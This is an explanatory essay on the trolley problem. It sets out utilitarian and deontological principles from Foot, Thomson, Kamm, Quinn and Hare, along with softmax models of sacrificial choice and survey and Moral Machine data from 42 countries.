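# Deontological and Utilitarian Accounts of the Trolley Problem, and How Choice Models Represent the Resistance to Killing Bystanders

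## What utilitarians and deontologists say about killing one to save five

The trolley problem is a set of thought experiments in moral philosophy in which someone can save several people, usually five, only by doing something that kills another person. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, in an essay about abortion, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the problem and added two of its best-known variants. Most people accept the killing in some variants and reject it in others, although the number of deaths is the same in each.

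Foot found it obvious that one should divert the trolley, as Conway and Kahane note in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange between a psychologist and a philosopher. The hard part is stating a principle that fits both this verdict and the equally confident verdict that one may not push a man off a bridge. Philosophers did not design these cases to be hard choices, but psychologists have since turned them into experiments, and other researchers have fitted formulas to the choices people make in them.

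### Switch, Footbridge and Loop

In Switch, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers who cannot get off the track in time. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) supposes that the driver has fainted and leaves the decision to a passer-by. The passer-by can save the five by throwing a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker who cannot escape either.

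In Footbridge, there is no side track, and you are standing on a bridge over the line between the trolley and the five workers. Only a very heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing next to you. If you push him onto the track, the trolley will kill him, but his body will stop it before it reaches the five.

Loop starts out like Switch, except that the side track curves round and joins up with the main track again. The one worker on it is big enough to stop the trolley by himself. Without him there, the trolley would run round the loop and hit the five from the other side, so throwing the switch saves them only because the trolley hits him. (In Thomson's version the bodies of the five would also stop the trolley, so the one worker is safe if nobody touches the switch.)

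### Adding up well-being

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the greatest total well-being, summed over everyone affected. Write w₁(a) for the well-being that person 1 will have if the agent does act a, w₂(a) for person 2, and so on. The total for that act is

W(a) = w₁(a) + w₂(a) + … + wₙ(a)

and the right act is the one with the largest W. Six people are at risk in Switch. Suppose that each of them has the same amount of well-being, w, still to come if he lives, and none if he dies. Diverting the trolley then gives 5w and leaving it alone gives w, a difference of 4w in favour of diverting.

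In Footbridge and Loop, the totals are again 5w if the five live and w if the one lives. The formula does not include the difference between turning a switch and pushing someone, or the extra stretch of track in Loop, so the verdict must be the same in all three cases.

The utilitarian case for killing one to save five relies on two simplifications. First, it assumes that all six people have equally much to lose. If the single worker stood to lose more than the other five combined, utilitarians would favour sparing him, and the same would be true in Footbridge and Loop. Second, it assumes that the act has no other consequences. A real push might fail to stop the trolley or leave people afraid to stand on bridges, and a utilitarian would count these effects. Philosophers stipulate them away to see what matters apart from them.

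Utilitarians are consequentialists, who all judge acts by their outcomes but disagree about which outcomes are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a standard criticism of consequentialism, that on a simple version of the view every act seems to be either obligatory or wrong. A utilitarian therefore has to hold that you *must* push the man, not merely that you may.

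Some consequentialists try to avoid that conclusion. They may judge general rules by their results and single acts by those rules, or they may recognise a duty not to make the world worse without a matching duty to make it better. Either view could rule out the push, but it is less clear what reason a consistent consequentialist would have to limit the pursuit of good outcomes in this way. When people call a trolley answer "utilitarian", they usually have the simple version of consequentialism in mind.

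### What a constraint might forbid

Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. The rules that make these acts wrong are called constraints. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good, and that do not come from special relationships to others. A duty not to kill strangers is therefore a constraint, but a father's duty to his own child is not. Some deontologists think constraints are absolute, while others think a large enough catastrophe can override them.

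A constraint also differs from a strong dislike of killings. Someone who merely thought killings very bad would kill one person to stop five murders, since that leaves fewer killings. On the familiar deontological views, you may not commit the forbidden act even to prevent other people from committing several acts of exactly the same kind, which critics find paradoxical. The constraint limits what you may do yourself and doesn't require you to minimize the total number of such acts.

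"Do not kill the bystander" could rest on at least three different rules, and they come apart once one applies them to cases.

The distinction between doing and allowing holds that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists deny this and their opponents almost universally accept it. A strict rule against doing harm forbids throwing the switch, because throwing it kills one person, while leaving it alone only lets five die. Many deontologists soften the rule so that it doesn't forbid redirecting an existing threat.

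A different rule forbids using a person as a means. Thomson tests for this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. In Switch the agent could, and no one would die. In Footbridge and Loop the agent could not, because nothing else would stop the trolley. The doctrine of double effect makes a similar distinction based on the agent's intentions. It holds that harm intended as a means is harder to justify than equal harm foreseen as a side effect.

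The rule might instead forbid intervening at all. Such a rule is much cruder than one against doing harm, because it would forbid turning the trolley even onto an empty side track, where it would harm nobody. The two rules also differ in Foot's original version, where the driver decides. A rule against intervening favours doing nothing. But Thomson thinks a driver who does nothing still drives the trolley into the five and kills them, so on her view a rule against killing does not favour doing nothing.

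| Rule, read strictly | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Switch with an empty side track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not do harm | forbids | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Do not use a person as a means | allows | forbids | forbids | allows |
| Do not intervene | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |

The rule against using people comes closest to matching the common judgment that killing one to save five is permissible in Switch but not in Footbridge. Loop is a problem for the rule. Thomson thought the agent may turn the trolley there too, since a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference, and deontologists still disagree about the case.

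### May, must and would

An act can be obligatory, wrong, or permissible without being obligatory. Deontologists often use the third category, but simple utilitarians almost never do, because they think an agent may choose freely only between acts that tie for the highest total utility.

Thomson reports that everyone she asked about the driver said that he *may* turn the trolley, but only some thought he *must*. She thinks the passer-by in Switch may also divert the trolley but does not have to. She suspects that diverting it wrongs the one worker, though she still considers it permissible. Most deontologists permit diverting in Switch. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) likewise summarises the standard positions by saying that consequentialists would intervene in both cases, while deontologists allow the switch but not the push.

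Professional philosophers' answers are consistent with this. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. When asked what one ought to do in Switch, 63.4% accepted or leaned toward switching and 13.3% toward not switching. In Footbridge, 22.0% favoured pushing and 56.0% favoured not pushing. The rest were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave some other answer. Consequentialism was favoured by 532 respondents and switching by 1,101, so even if every consequentialist favoured switching, more than half of those who favoured it had not endorsed consequentialism.

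A table on the PhilPapers results page for Switch combines the two questions for 1,401 of the respondents:

| | Endorsed pushing | Did not endorse pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed switching | 370 | 690 |
| Did not endorse switching | 7 | 334 |

About half of them favored diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. Almost nobody favored pushing but not diverting. The word "ought" makes the question hard to answer for philosophers who agree with Thomson that diverting the trolley is optional, because none of the standard answers clearly fits their view. Of the 63 who gave an alternative view, nine wrote some spelling of "permissible", and others wrote "both" or "either".

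Psychology experimenters often code a refusal to sacrifice the one as "deontological" and the choice to sacrifice him as "utilitarian". This practice looks doubtful because the labels match what the two camps recommend in Footbridge but not in Switch, where a deontologist can think it permissible to throw the switch and someone who refuses may simply dislike getting involved. Conway and Kahane describe participants who refuse to act regardless of the reason, the harm or the consequences, so these participants are not following any constraint that a deontologist would recognise.

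The labels have some basis. Among 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, self-described consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. But other people who give the consequentialists' answer may not share their reasons. People with psychopathic traits also accept sacrifices more readily, which seems to reflect a weaker aversion to hurting people rather than a greater concern for the overall good. "Sacrificial choice" is a safer name for killing or harming one person to save more, because it doesn't imply a motive.

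Studies also differ in what they measure. Some researchers ask for a moral judgement, either whether an act is permissible or what one ought to do. Others ask participants to predict what they *would* do. A few put participants in a situation where they have to act, and record what they do. Someone can, without contradiction, judge that diverting the trolley is permissible, say that they would not do it, and then do it when faced with the choice. A percentage from one kind of study is therefore weak evidence of what another kind would find.

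### From values to probabilities

People facing the same case do not all choose alike, so a model of their choices has to produce percentages. Choice modellers do this in two steps. They begin with a value function, a formula that gives each option a number built from its features. In the simplest model that Agrawal and colleagues use, the value of saving one side is the sum of the utilities of those on it:

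v = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

This has the same form as the utilitarian's total, but a utilitarian puts in how much well-being is at stake for each person, while a modeller estimates the u's from what people chose. The estimated u's may therefore be higher for children than for adults, or for people than for cats.

The second step turns values into probabilities. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its value advantage over the alternative. With options A and B it is

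P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B))

where e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(v_A), and writing d for the difference v_A − v_B, gives a shorter form:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

P depends only on d, the difference between the two values, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. When d = 0, e^0 is 1 and P is 1/2, so two equally good options are each chosen half the time. When d = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and P is 1/1.37, or about 73%.

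Odds are often easier to work with than probabilities. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, P/(1 − P). Under the softmax rule, the odds equal e^d, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, equals d.

| Value difference d (log-odds) | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
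| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

The same increase in d changes the probability less when d is further from zero. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only ten. Log-odds are better for comparing influences on a choice, since a feature worth one unit of value always changes them by one.

The softmax rule describes choices but doesn't explain why they vary. If 73% of answers are A, each person could have about a 73% chance of choosing A, or 73% of people could always choose A while the rest never do. When each person answers only once, both cases produce the same data. The units of u also have no fixed moral meaning, since a larger u for each life may just mean that people chose more consistently.

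A value function that only counts lives gives the same answer in Switch, Loop and Footbridge. If each life saved is worth half a unit, killing one to save five gives d = 2, and the model predicts that 88% of people will do it in each case. Suppose that 88% did divert the trolley in Switch but only 50% pushed the man in Footbridge (invented figures, chosen for easy arithmetic). The log-odds would be 2 in Switch and 0 in Footbridge. This difference of 2 would measure the extra resistance to killing the bystander by pushing him, and a modeller could reproduce it by adding a term of −2 to the value of the push.

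## Why Foot and Thomson thought killing the one could be wrong

Foot (1967) introduced the runaway trolley (a tram, in her telling) in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, where she compared its driver with a judge. In the judge's case, rioters will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it, but he could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both he and the driver can save five people by killing one. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, while most of us would be appalled at the frame-up. Corrupting the courts is only part of what appals us, because it is still horrifying if a private citizen kills someone and passes him off as the criminal.

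Foot gave a similar pair of cases from medicine. A doctor is about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five others arrive who each need only a fifth of it. It seems right to save the five, but not to kill a man and make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save just as many people.

### Foot's doubts about double effect

The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation of both pairs. The judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver only foresees a death that is of no use to him. Foot had once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, and she still thought they had some merit. If the man on the track found a foothold on the side of the tunnel, the driver would not jump off and kill him with a crowbar. But if the judge's victim proves hard to hang, the judge has to kill him some other way. In real life, then, aiming at a death makes it more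 certain. Foot points out that we can remove this difference by supposing that both deaths are certain, which leaves the question of whether the aim matters in itself.

Her counterexample is a hospital where making a certain gas would save five patients but release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, like the death of the man on the track, but making the gas still seems wrong. A defender of double effect can correctly reply that the doctrine only *sometimes* permits causing harm that one foresees but doesn't intend. But the numbers are the same in both cases, so some other principle has to explain why the driver may go ahead and the hospital may not.

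Deciding what counts as part of the agent's aim is also a problem. Foot describes cavers with dynamite who are trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the only exit. They might say that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Foot thinks the doctrine's supporters would rightly reject this defence but would then need a test for when a harm is "too close" to the plan to count as a side effect.

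Foot's own proposal distinguishes negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, and does not rely on intentions. She uses "positive duty" broadly enough to include charity, and holds that negative duties are generally stricter. The driver has a negative duty to the five and another to the one, and since he cannot keep both, he should do the least injury. The doctor with the scarce drug is choosing between positive duties. The judge, the maker of the serum and the hospital with the gas would all have to injure someone in order to aid others, so the reasoning about the driver does not apply to them. The same distinction applies to blackmail. If a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless you torture one, your duty not to torture is stricter than your duty to stop him.

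This distinction differs from the one between acts and omissions. An actor who fails to turn up has spoiled the performance, although he only stayed away. Foot wanted to show that someone can reject double effect without deciding every case by the size of the evil. She did not claim that one may *never* injure one person to help others, however great the difference in numbers.

In a short reply printed straight after Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe disputed the claim that the doctor should divide the drug among the five patients rather than give the whole dose to the one. She argued that a doctor who gives it to the one wrongs nobody, since none of the five can say that the drug was owed to him in particular, and it didn't go to waste. Anscombe agreed that their greater number is a good reason to help the five, but denied that someone who helps the one instead has acted badly. Critics of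 utilitarianism therefore disagree about whether one should save more people even when nobody has to be killed.

### A passenger, a bystander and a surgeon

Foot's explanation depends on the driver being about to kill five people. In "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem" (1976), Thomson asked why Edward, the driver, may turn his trolley when David, a surgeon, may not cut up a healthy man for his organs. As *Thomson against Foot* recounts, she then introduced Frank, a passenger on a trolley whose driver has died of shock after announcing that the brakes have failed. If Frank does nothing, he lets five people die, but he doesn't kill them. If he may turn the trolley, then one may sometimes injure one person to aid five, and Foot's ranking of duties can't explain why David's operation is wrong.

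Thomson first answered that it matters what the agent acts on. Frank does something to the trolley, while someone who pushes a man off a footbridge does something to the man. She soon became dissatisfied with this answer, and in 1985 she said she had been "blundering around in the dark" in the earlier paper.

In the 1985 paper, Thomson replaces Frank with a passer-by at the switch and describes the surgeon's case in more detail. Five of the surgeon's patients need organs, and a young man in for a check-up has the right blood type but declines to donate. Thomson then supposes that the five are dying because the surgeon carelessly gave them the wrong chemical, or even because he poisoned them to inherit their money and now repents. If he lets them die, he will have killed five people, and if he operates, he will have killed only one. Thomson holds that he still may not operate. Killing five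 may well be worse than killing one, but that ranking doesn't settle what he may do now, when he must choose between killing one person and failing to rescue five.

To explain the difference, Thomson takes up the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights "trump" utilities, so that producing more well-being isn't enough to justify infringing a right. This would work if the surgeon infringed the young man's right to life and the bystander infringed no right of the workman's. But turning the trolley onto the workman would plainly infringe his right if nobody were on the other track, and it is unclear why he should lose that right because five people need saving when the young man keeps his. Saying that the workman lacks the right because turning the trolley is permissible would assume what needs to be explained. He also didn't accept the risk when he took the job, and Thomson thinks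 the verdict would be the same if the six were children.

So she supposes that both agents infringe a right, and looks for something that could justify the bystander in doing so. She finds it in two facts about how he saves the five:

- He makes something that already threatens the five threaten the one instead.
- He does this by means that don't in themselves infringe any stringent right of the one.

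Thomson calls the resulting permission a "distributive exemption". It lets people redirect a harm that will strike somebody anyway, so that it strikes fewer people. The surgeon fails the first condition because organ failure threatens his patients, and he would not be passing that on to the young man. The hospital with the gas fails it too. But if lethal fumes were already drifting from the building next door towards a room with five patients, it would be permissible to deflect them towards a room with one.

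In Footbridge the first condition holds, since the trolley that threatened the five now threatens the man. But pushing him off the bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a track does not wrong the man there if the trolley happens to miss him. Even if you only had to wobble a loose handrail the man on the bridge was leaning on, you would still infringe his rights, because Thomson counts as part of the means everything you must bring about for the plan to work, including toppling him. Trivial rights matter less. Many people told Thomson that the bystander may borrow the workman's nail file without permission if he needs it to work the switch.

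The exemption also permits turning the trolley in Loop, which a rule against using people would forbid. The trolley already threatened the five, and turning it does not itself infringe any stringent right.

The exemption fits Thomson's judgments very well because she built it from them. She admits that it isn't clear to her why only redirecting burdens should be exempt. She gives no independent reason to change their mind to someone who doesn't share her judgment about Loop, or who thinks that saving five justifies killing one as much in the surgeon's case as in the bystander's.

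### Why Thomson came to think the bystander may not turn the trolley

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson gave up the judgment that had caused all the trouble. She imagined a bystander with three options. He can do nothing and let the five die, throw the switch to the right and kill one workman, or throw it to the left and kill himself. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, both reconstruct the argument that follows:

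1. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and can pay for it himself, may not make another person pay instead. So the bystander must not kill the workman to save the five if he could kill himself to save them.
2. Morality doesn't require him to die for five strangers. He may let them die if killing himself is the only permissible way to save them.
3. With three options, therefore, he may do nothing, and he may not turn the trolley onto the workman.
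4. In Switch he can't turn the trolley onto himself. Suppose that he wouldn't have done so if he could. Then he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to make the workman pay a price that he would have refused to pay.
5. Suppose instead that he would have sacrificed himself. The workman still hasn't agreed to die, and has no duty to agree.
6. Either way, the bystander in Switch must let the five die.

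To support the first premise, Thomson compares the bystander to someone who wants to give money to Oxfam but steals it because he doesn't feel like spending his own. Turning the trolley onto the workman is worse, she adds, because it kills him. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem?* (2012) quotes this passage and her more surprising claim that a readiness to die simply on learning that five others would live is "a sign of a serious moral defect".

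If the argument works, the bystander may not kill in either Switch or Footbridge, so the two cases no longer need different verdicts and Foot's explanation is viable again. Thomson thinks a driver must turn the trolley, onto himself if he can, because he would otherwise kill five people unjustly. A bystander who does nothing treats nobody unjustly. Thomson suspects that people approve of turning the trolley only because it looks like a less drastic assault than a push.

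The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. Shaver imagines someone who would not put up with even a blackened toenail to save five lives. He can hardly feel entitled to blacken another person's toenail, but he still ought to do it rather than let five people die. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft as a young man might be in no position to feel entitled to introduce one, but a draft could still be the right policy. What someone would refuse to do reflects his character, and people with bad characters can act rightly. Oddly, the premise would also give no reason against turning the trolley if an unwilling bystander handed the switch to somebody who would have been willing to die for the five.

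The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise. Shaver points out that everyone who approved of turning the trolley already knew that the workman hadn't consented. If his lack of consent is decisive, Thomson could have said so at the start and left out the third option.

Kamm disputes the first premise by distinguishing between demanding that someone sacrifice himself and doing something that imposes a loss on him. You may give evidence that convicts a man, though neither of you would have to testify against himself. You may give your spare life preserver to five drowning strangers instead of to one, even if you would have kept it had you needed it yourself. The one dies because of your choice, without consenting, and you wouldn't have accepted the same loss. Thomson would answer that this is letting die, while Switch is killing. But then her argument depends mainly on the distinction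 between killing and letting die, and the principle about bearing the burden of one's own good deeds adds little.

One could repair the principle by ignoring what the bystander is willing to do and letting him impose a burden on another person only if he would have been *required* to bear it himself. This gives the right answer about the toenail and still forbids turning the trolley. Shaver replies that people are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than they are of any such rule, so the case counts against the rule.

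Suppose the driver can avoid running down the five only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Foot's account and Thomson's 2008 account both seem to allow this, because he would be killing one instead of killing five. Kamm thinks it is as wrong as the surgeon's operation, and it is hard to disagree with her if one thought the push was wrong. If she is right, the distinction between killing and letting die can't be the whole explanation, because some ways of killing the one seem to be ruled out even for a person who will otherwise kill more.

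Kamm also offers an argument for Thomson's conclusion that she considers stronger than any Thomson gave. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it kills one person, or right, where it blocks a path he needs to rescue five others from an unrelated danger. It seems that he should turn it right and let those five die rather than kill the one. This raises the question of why he may kill one rather than let five die in Switch. Kamm answers that the five in Switch have a complaint about being hit by a trolley, while the five in her case would only go without help that he was free not to give. She is not very confident in this answer, and it does look ad hoc.

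Thomson's later view remains coherent after these replies, and it has the merit of treating Switch and Footbridge alike. But it rests mostly on the claim that killing is worse than letting die, which Foot had already made in 1967. Most philosophers in the 2020 survey disagreed with Thomson and favoured switching. Even the sympathetic post from Bleeding Heart Libertarians raises a doubt about smaller harms. If the bystander can't take the loss himself, it seems fine for him to save the five by running over the other man's toe, or his iPod, and it isn't obvious how large the loss must be before imposing it on the other man becomes wrong.

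### Double effect and permissible harm

If it matters how the one dies, double effect is worth reconsidering. The American philosopher Warren Quinn restated it in 1989 to avoid the difficulty about the cavers. He uses the term direct agency for cases where an agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves his purpose, and the victim comes to harm through it. The agent need not intend the victim's death, or even any harm. Quinn holds that direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency, in which the victim's involvement plays no part in the plan. The cavers can't excuse themselves by saying that they only wanted the man out of the way, since they mean to do something to him that kills him. Quinn bases the distinction on the idea that someone who harms through direct agency treats the victim as if he were there for other people's purposes.

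In the trolley cases, Quinn's version gives the same verdicts as a rule against using people, so it counts against turning the trolley in Loop. This is a problem only for those who agree with Thomson that turning it is permissible. Foot's gas case is a more serious problem. The patient in the next room is no part of the plan, so the restated doctrine, like the old one, does not count against releasing the gas. Quinn defended a separate principle about doing and allowing, which would count against releasing it. But the bystander in Switch also does harm in order to give aid, so adding that principle brings back the question that Thomson put to Foot.

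Some philosophers object to any principle of this type on the grounds that intentions affect how we judge the agent and not whether he may act. Kamm gives the example of a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is on the other track and he wants him dead. He is a bad man, but it seems that he may still turn it. (Whether ordinary people's judgments follow the line between means and side effects is something that psychologists have tested by experiment.)

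Kamm's own proposal is to judge the killing by the causal structure of the rescue instead of the agent's intentions. In Switch, the trolley's moving away is itself the five's being free of it, rather than a cause of their being free, and if nothing else threatens them, they are saved. She calls being saved the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's moving away. In another case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by steering a second, harmless trolley into it, and the second trolley runs someone over on the way. The second trolley's movement kills the one and is a mere means, something that helps to produce the rescue but isn't part of it. Kamm expects most people to think this wrong, although the bystander only turns a trolley and the death is a side effect.

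Her principle of permissible harm, in rough form, has two parts:

- An act may be permissible if the lesser harm results from the greater good itself, from a component of that good, or from means that have the good as their noncausal flip side.
- An act is impermissible if a mere means to the greater good directly causes the lesser harm, or if a mere means brings about a harm that is itself a mere means to the good.

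The first part covers more than redirected threats. Suppose the five are sitting on a giant turntable, and turning it moves them out of the trolley's path to a spot where their weight sets off a rockslide that kills someone. Kamm thinks turning it is permissible. The rocks never threatened the five, so Thomson's distributive exemption doesn't apply, but the death results from the five being safe. The second part rules out the push and the gas. It also implies that a driver might be allowed to turn his trolley in a way that kills two people, but not to topple one man in front of it, even though toppling him would kill fewer people.

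Loop is a harder case because the man has to be hit for the five to survive, which makes it look like Footbridge. But the trolley heads back toward the five only because the bystander turned it. Apart from that new danger, turning the trolley has already freed them from everything that threatened them, and the man's being hit keeps them free. Kamm concludes that her principle might permit turning the trolley. It would not permit giving the trolley an extra push just to make sure it hits the man, if the push wasn't needed to get it away from the five. Nor would it permit turning the trolley if the five were also in the path of a runaway tractor and the man's body was needed to stop it. The tractor was a danger from the start, so turning the trolley would not yet have saved the five, and the man's death would not be preserving a rescue.

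Kamm herself provides a counterexample. Suppose the tractor is still coming, but the turned trolley rolls over a switch that stops the tractor, and the man on the side track dies only as a side effect. Turning the trolley now seems permissible. But the principle as stated doesn't permit it, because removing the trolley doesn't save the five while the tractor is still coming. The principle also permits too much in another case. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people, and one can turn it either towards a single bystander or towards a machine with which one is voluntarily keeping five others alive. Kamm thinks one should sacrifice the machine, but the principle would allow killing the bystander.

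The table applies each principle to the main cases. "Driver" is Foot's original case, and "Gas" is her hospital.

| Principle | Driver | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | Gas | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot 1967 and Thomson 2008: not killing outranks saving | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | Lets the driver topple a man to stop the trolley |
| Thomson 1985: redirecting a threat | permits | permits | permits | forbids | forbids | Doesn't cover the turntable; no reason given for the exemption |
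| Double effect, including Quinn's version | permits | permits | forbids | forbids | permits | No objection to the gas |
| Kamm: permissible harm | permits | permits | probably permits | forbids | forbids | Doesn't permit turning the trolley when it also stops the tractor |

The verdicts in the table are what each principle would imply if it were the only one in force and could not be outweighed, which is a stricter reading than Foot or Quinn intended. Even so, the later principles fit the common judgments better than Foot's does, by being more complicated. Kamm thinks hers might rest on a deeper idea, that turning the trolley merely *substitutes* the one for the five as the person in danger, while pushing him *subordinates* him to them. If that is right, the principle would express respect for persons and explain why there is a side constraint (Robert Nozick's term) against some killings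 and not others. But she doesn't develop the idea in these lectures, and without it one can reasonably wonder why the difference between causing a rescue and constituting one should matter to the man under the trolley.

### What a utilitarian can say

A utilitarian could easily fill in a row of the table by requiring the sacrifice in every column, but that would include the surgeon's operation. Utilitarians who don't want simply to insist that the surgeon must operate need to explain why so many people find the operation monstrous.

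The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known explanation, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the critical level, people work out which act or general rule would have the best results. At the intuitive level, where they spend most of their lives, they follow rules absorbed so deeply that breaking them feels terrible. People need such rules because they are short of time and information and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is for the best. A surgeon who felt free to calculate before each check-up whether killing the patient would do more good would sometimes get it wrong, and no one would go to see him. Someone reasoning at the critical level would therefore conclude that people should be brought up with a horror of killing.

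On Hare's view, a decent person will recoil from the push in Footbridge, and it is good that he does. But the rule was made for situations people actually face. If the agent somehow knew that pushing would save five lives and do no other harm, pushing would be right, and his horror would come from a sound rule applied to a case it was not meant for. Hare disagrees with consequentialists who think the rule determines whether the act is right.

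The difference between attacking people and endangering them gives this some support. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) notes that direct attacks and harmful side effects often come with radically different probabilities of harm and benefit, and asks whether any intrinsic moral difference remains after accounting for this. Foot makes a similar point in her remark about the crowbar. The judge has to make sure that his victim dies, while the driver can hope that the person on the track will jump clear. A utilitarian could say that our rules are stricter about attacks because attacks usually do more harm, and that we remain strict even when a philosopher stipulates that the harm is equal.

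Hare's account still needs a fairly detailed rule. "Never kill an innocent person" would make people recoil from Switch as much as from Footbridge, and they don't. A rule against assaulting people would fit their answers better, but one would have to show that it is the most useful rule to teach, not just that it fits. Deontologists can also answer the charge that the cases are too strange for our intuitions to be worth anything. Kamm compares the cases to scientific experiments, which are deliberately artificial because ordinary life seldom separates the factors one wants to test. And a deontologist can agree that a rule against killing is useful but deny that its usefulness makes the push wrong. On the deontologist's view, the push would wrong the man, and Hare's account gives that fact no weight of its own.

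In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the American philosopher Peter Unger challenged the intuitions in another way, arguing that people's verdicts depend on how many options a case contains. When the only choice is between letting several people die and sending a heavy man into the trolley's path, most people reject using the man. Unger then put the same act at the end of a list, after options such as turning the trolley onto a smaller group of people, and found that it began to look acceptable, even the best thing to do. He thought that with two options people mentally set the heavy man apart as uninvolved, while the intermediate options break down this separation and leave people comparing only the number of deaths. If he is right, the resistance to pushing the man comes from how the case is framed. But the longer list could equally mislead people by making the man's death seem like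 just another option in a series, so the shift alone doesn't show which verdict to trust.

Unger also devised a three-option case much like the one Thomson used twelve years later. As Kamm describes it, Unger holds that a bystander may turn a trolley from six people onto three, but that if he would do this, he should turn it onto one person instead, even if that person is himself. Unger and Thomson agree that you shouldn't do to others what you would refuse to do to yourself, but Unger infers that you should be prepared to die, while Thomson infers that you should leave the switch alone. Kamm rejects their shared premise. She thinks a bystander may turn the trolley onto a stranger without being willing to turn it onto himself, as long as he accepts that the stranger, if able, might permissibly send it back.

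## How many people refuse to sacrifice one in 42 countries

Thomson's and Kamm's arguments often start from what most people would say about a case. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how large numbers of people in those countries responded to Switch, Loop and Footbridge. The responses came from Moral Machine, a website the researchers had set up mainly to study choices about self-driving cars, which also had a "Classic" mode with only these three cases. In each case, a man in blue notices an empty boxcar rolling out of control towards five people. Visitors were asked "What should the man in blue do?" and chose between two captioned pictures, one showing him acting and the other showing him doing nothing. The Footbridge description includes the detail that the man in blue is too light to slow the boxcar himself,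 so he can't save the five by jumping.

Participants saw the cases in random order. Awad and colleagues kept only people who answered all three, and only countries with at least 200 such participants. This left 70,000 participants in 42 countries, who answered in ten languages between June 2017 and March 2019.

In every country, more participants chose the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. The percentages below are averages over countries, and the odds and log-odds are calculated from these averages.

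| Case | Chose to sacrifice the one | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 4.3 to 1 | 1.45 |
| Loop | 72% | 2.6 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Footbridge | 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 0.04 |

The same people answered all three cases, so on average at least 30% of them (81% minus 51%) must have sacrificed the one in Switch and spared him in Footbridge.

### The gaps between the cases

A value function that counts only lives would give the same log-odds in all three cases. The actual log-odds fall by about 0.5 from Switch to Loop and by another 0.9 from Loop to Footbridge. A modeller could represent this extra resistance by subtracting 0.5 from the value of acting in Loop and 1.4 from the value of acting in Footbridge. If the log-odds of 1.45 in Switch came entirely from the net four lives saved, each life would be worth about 0.36 units, and the extra resistance in Footbridge would offset nearly all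 the value of those four lives.

But some people may also be reluctant to throw the switch. If so, 1.45 is the value of four lives minus that reluctance. We can't estimate the reluctance from these three cases, because saving the five always requires acting and always kills one person. The gaps therefore measure how much *more* people resist killing in Loop and Footbridge than in Switch, not their total resistance.

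Loop lies a little over a third of the way from Switch to Footbridge on the log-odds scale. Most participants thought the man should divert the boxcar in Loop, whereas Thomson held only that he may. But the extra track evidently made a difference to some participants, although Thomson thought it could hardly matter.

Awad and colleagues put the difference between Switch and Loop at about 0.10 in Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. That figure doesn't match their averages. The formula is

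h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

and with p₁ = 0.81 and p₂ = 0.72 it gives about 0.21. Leaving out the 2s gives 0.11, which may be how the smaller number arose, or it may describe the countries with the largest samples instead of the average country. The difference is small by the usual conventions either way. Loop and Footbridge are about 0.44 apart.

### Relational mobility and the fear of disapproval

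The gap between Switch and Loop seems much the same everywhere. It varied a lot among countries with few participants and much less among countries with many, as one would expect if most of the variation were sampling error. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, and Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge.

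Countries also differ in how willing people are to sacrifice anyone at all. Earlier studies had found Eastern participants less willing than Western ones, but they often compared China or Japan with the United States. In the website data, people in the United States are among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan are among the least willing in the East, so these comparisons probably exaggerated the difference.

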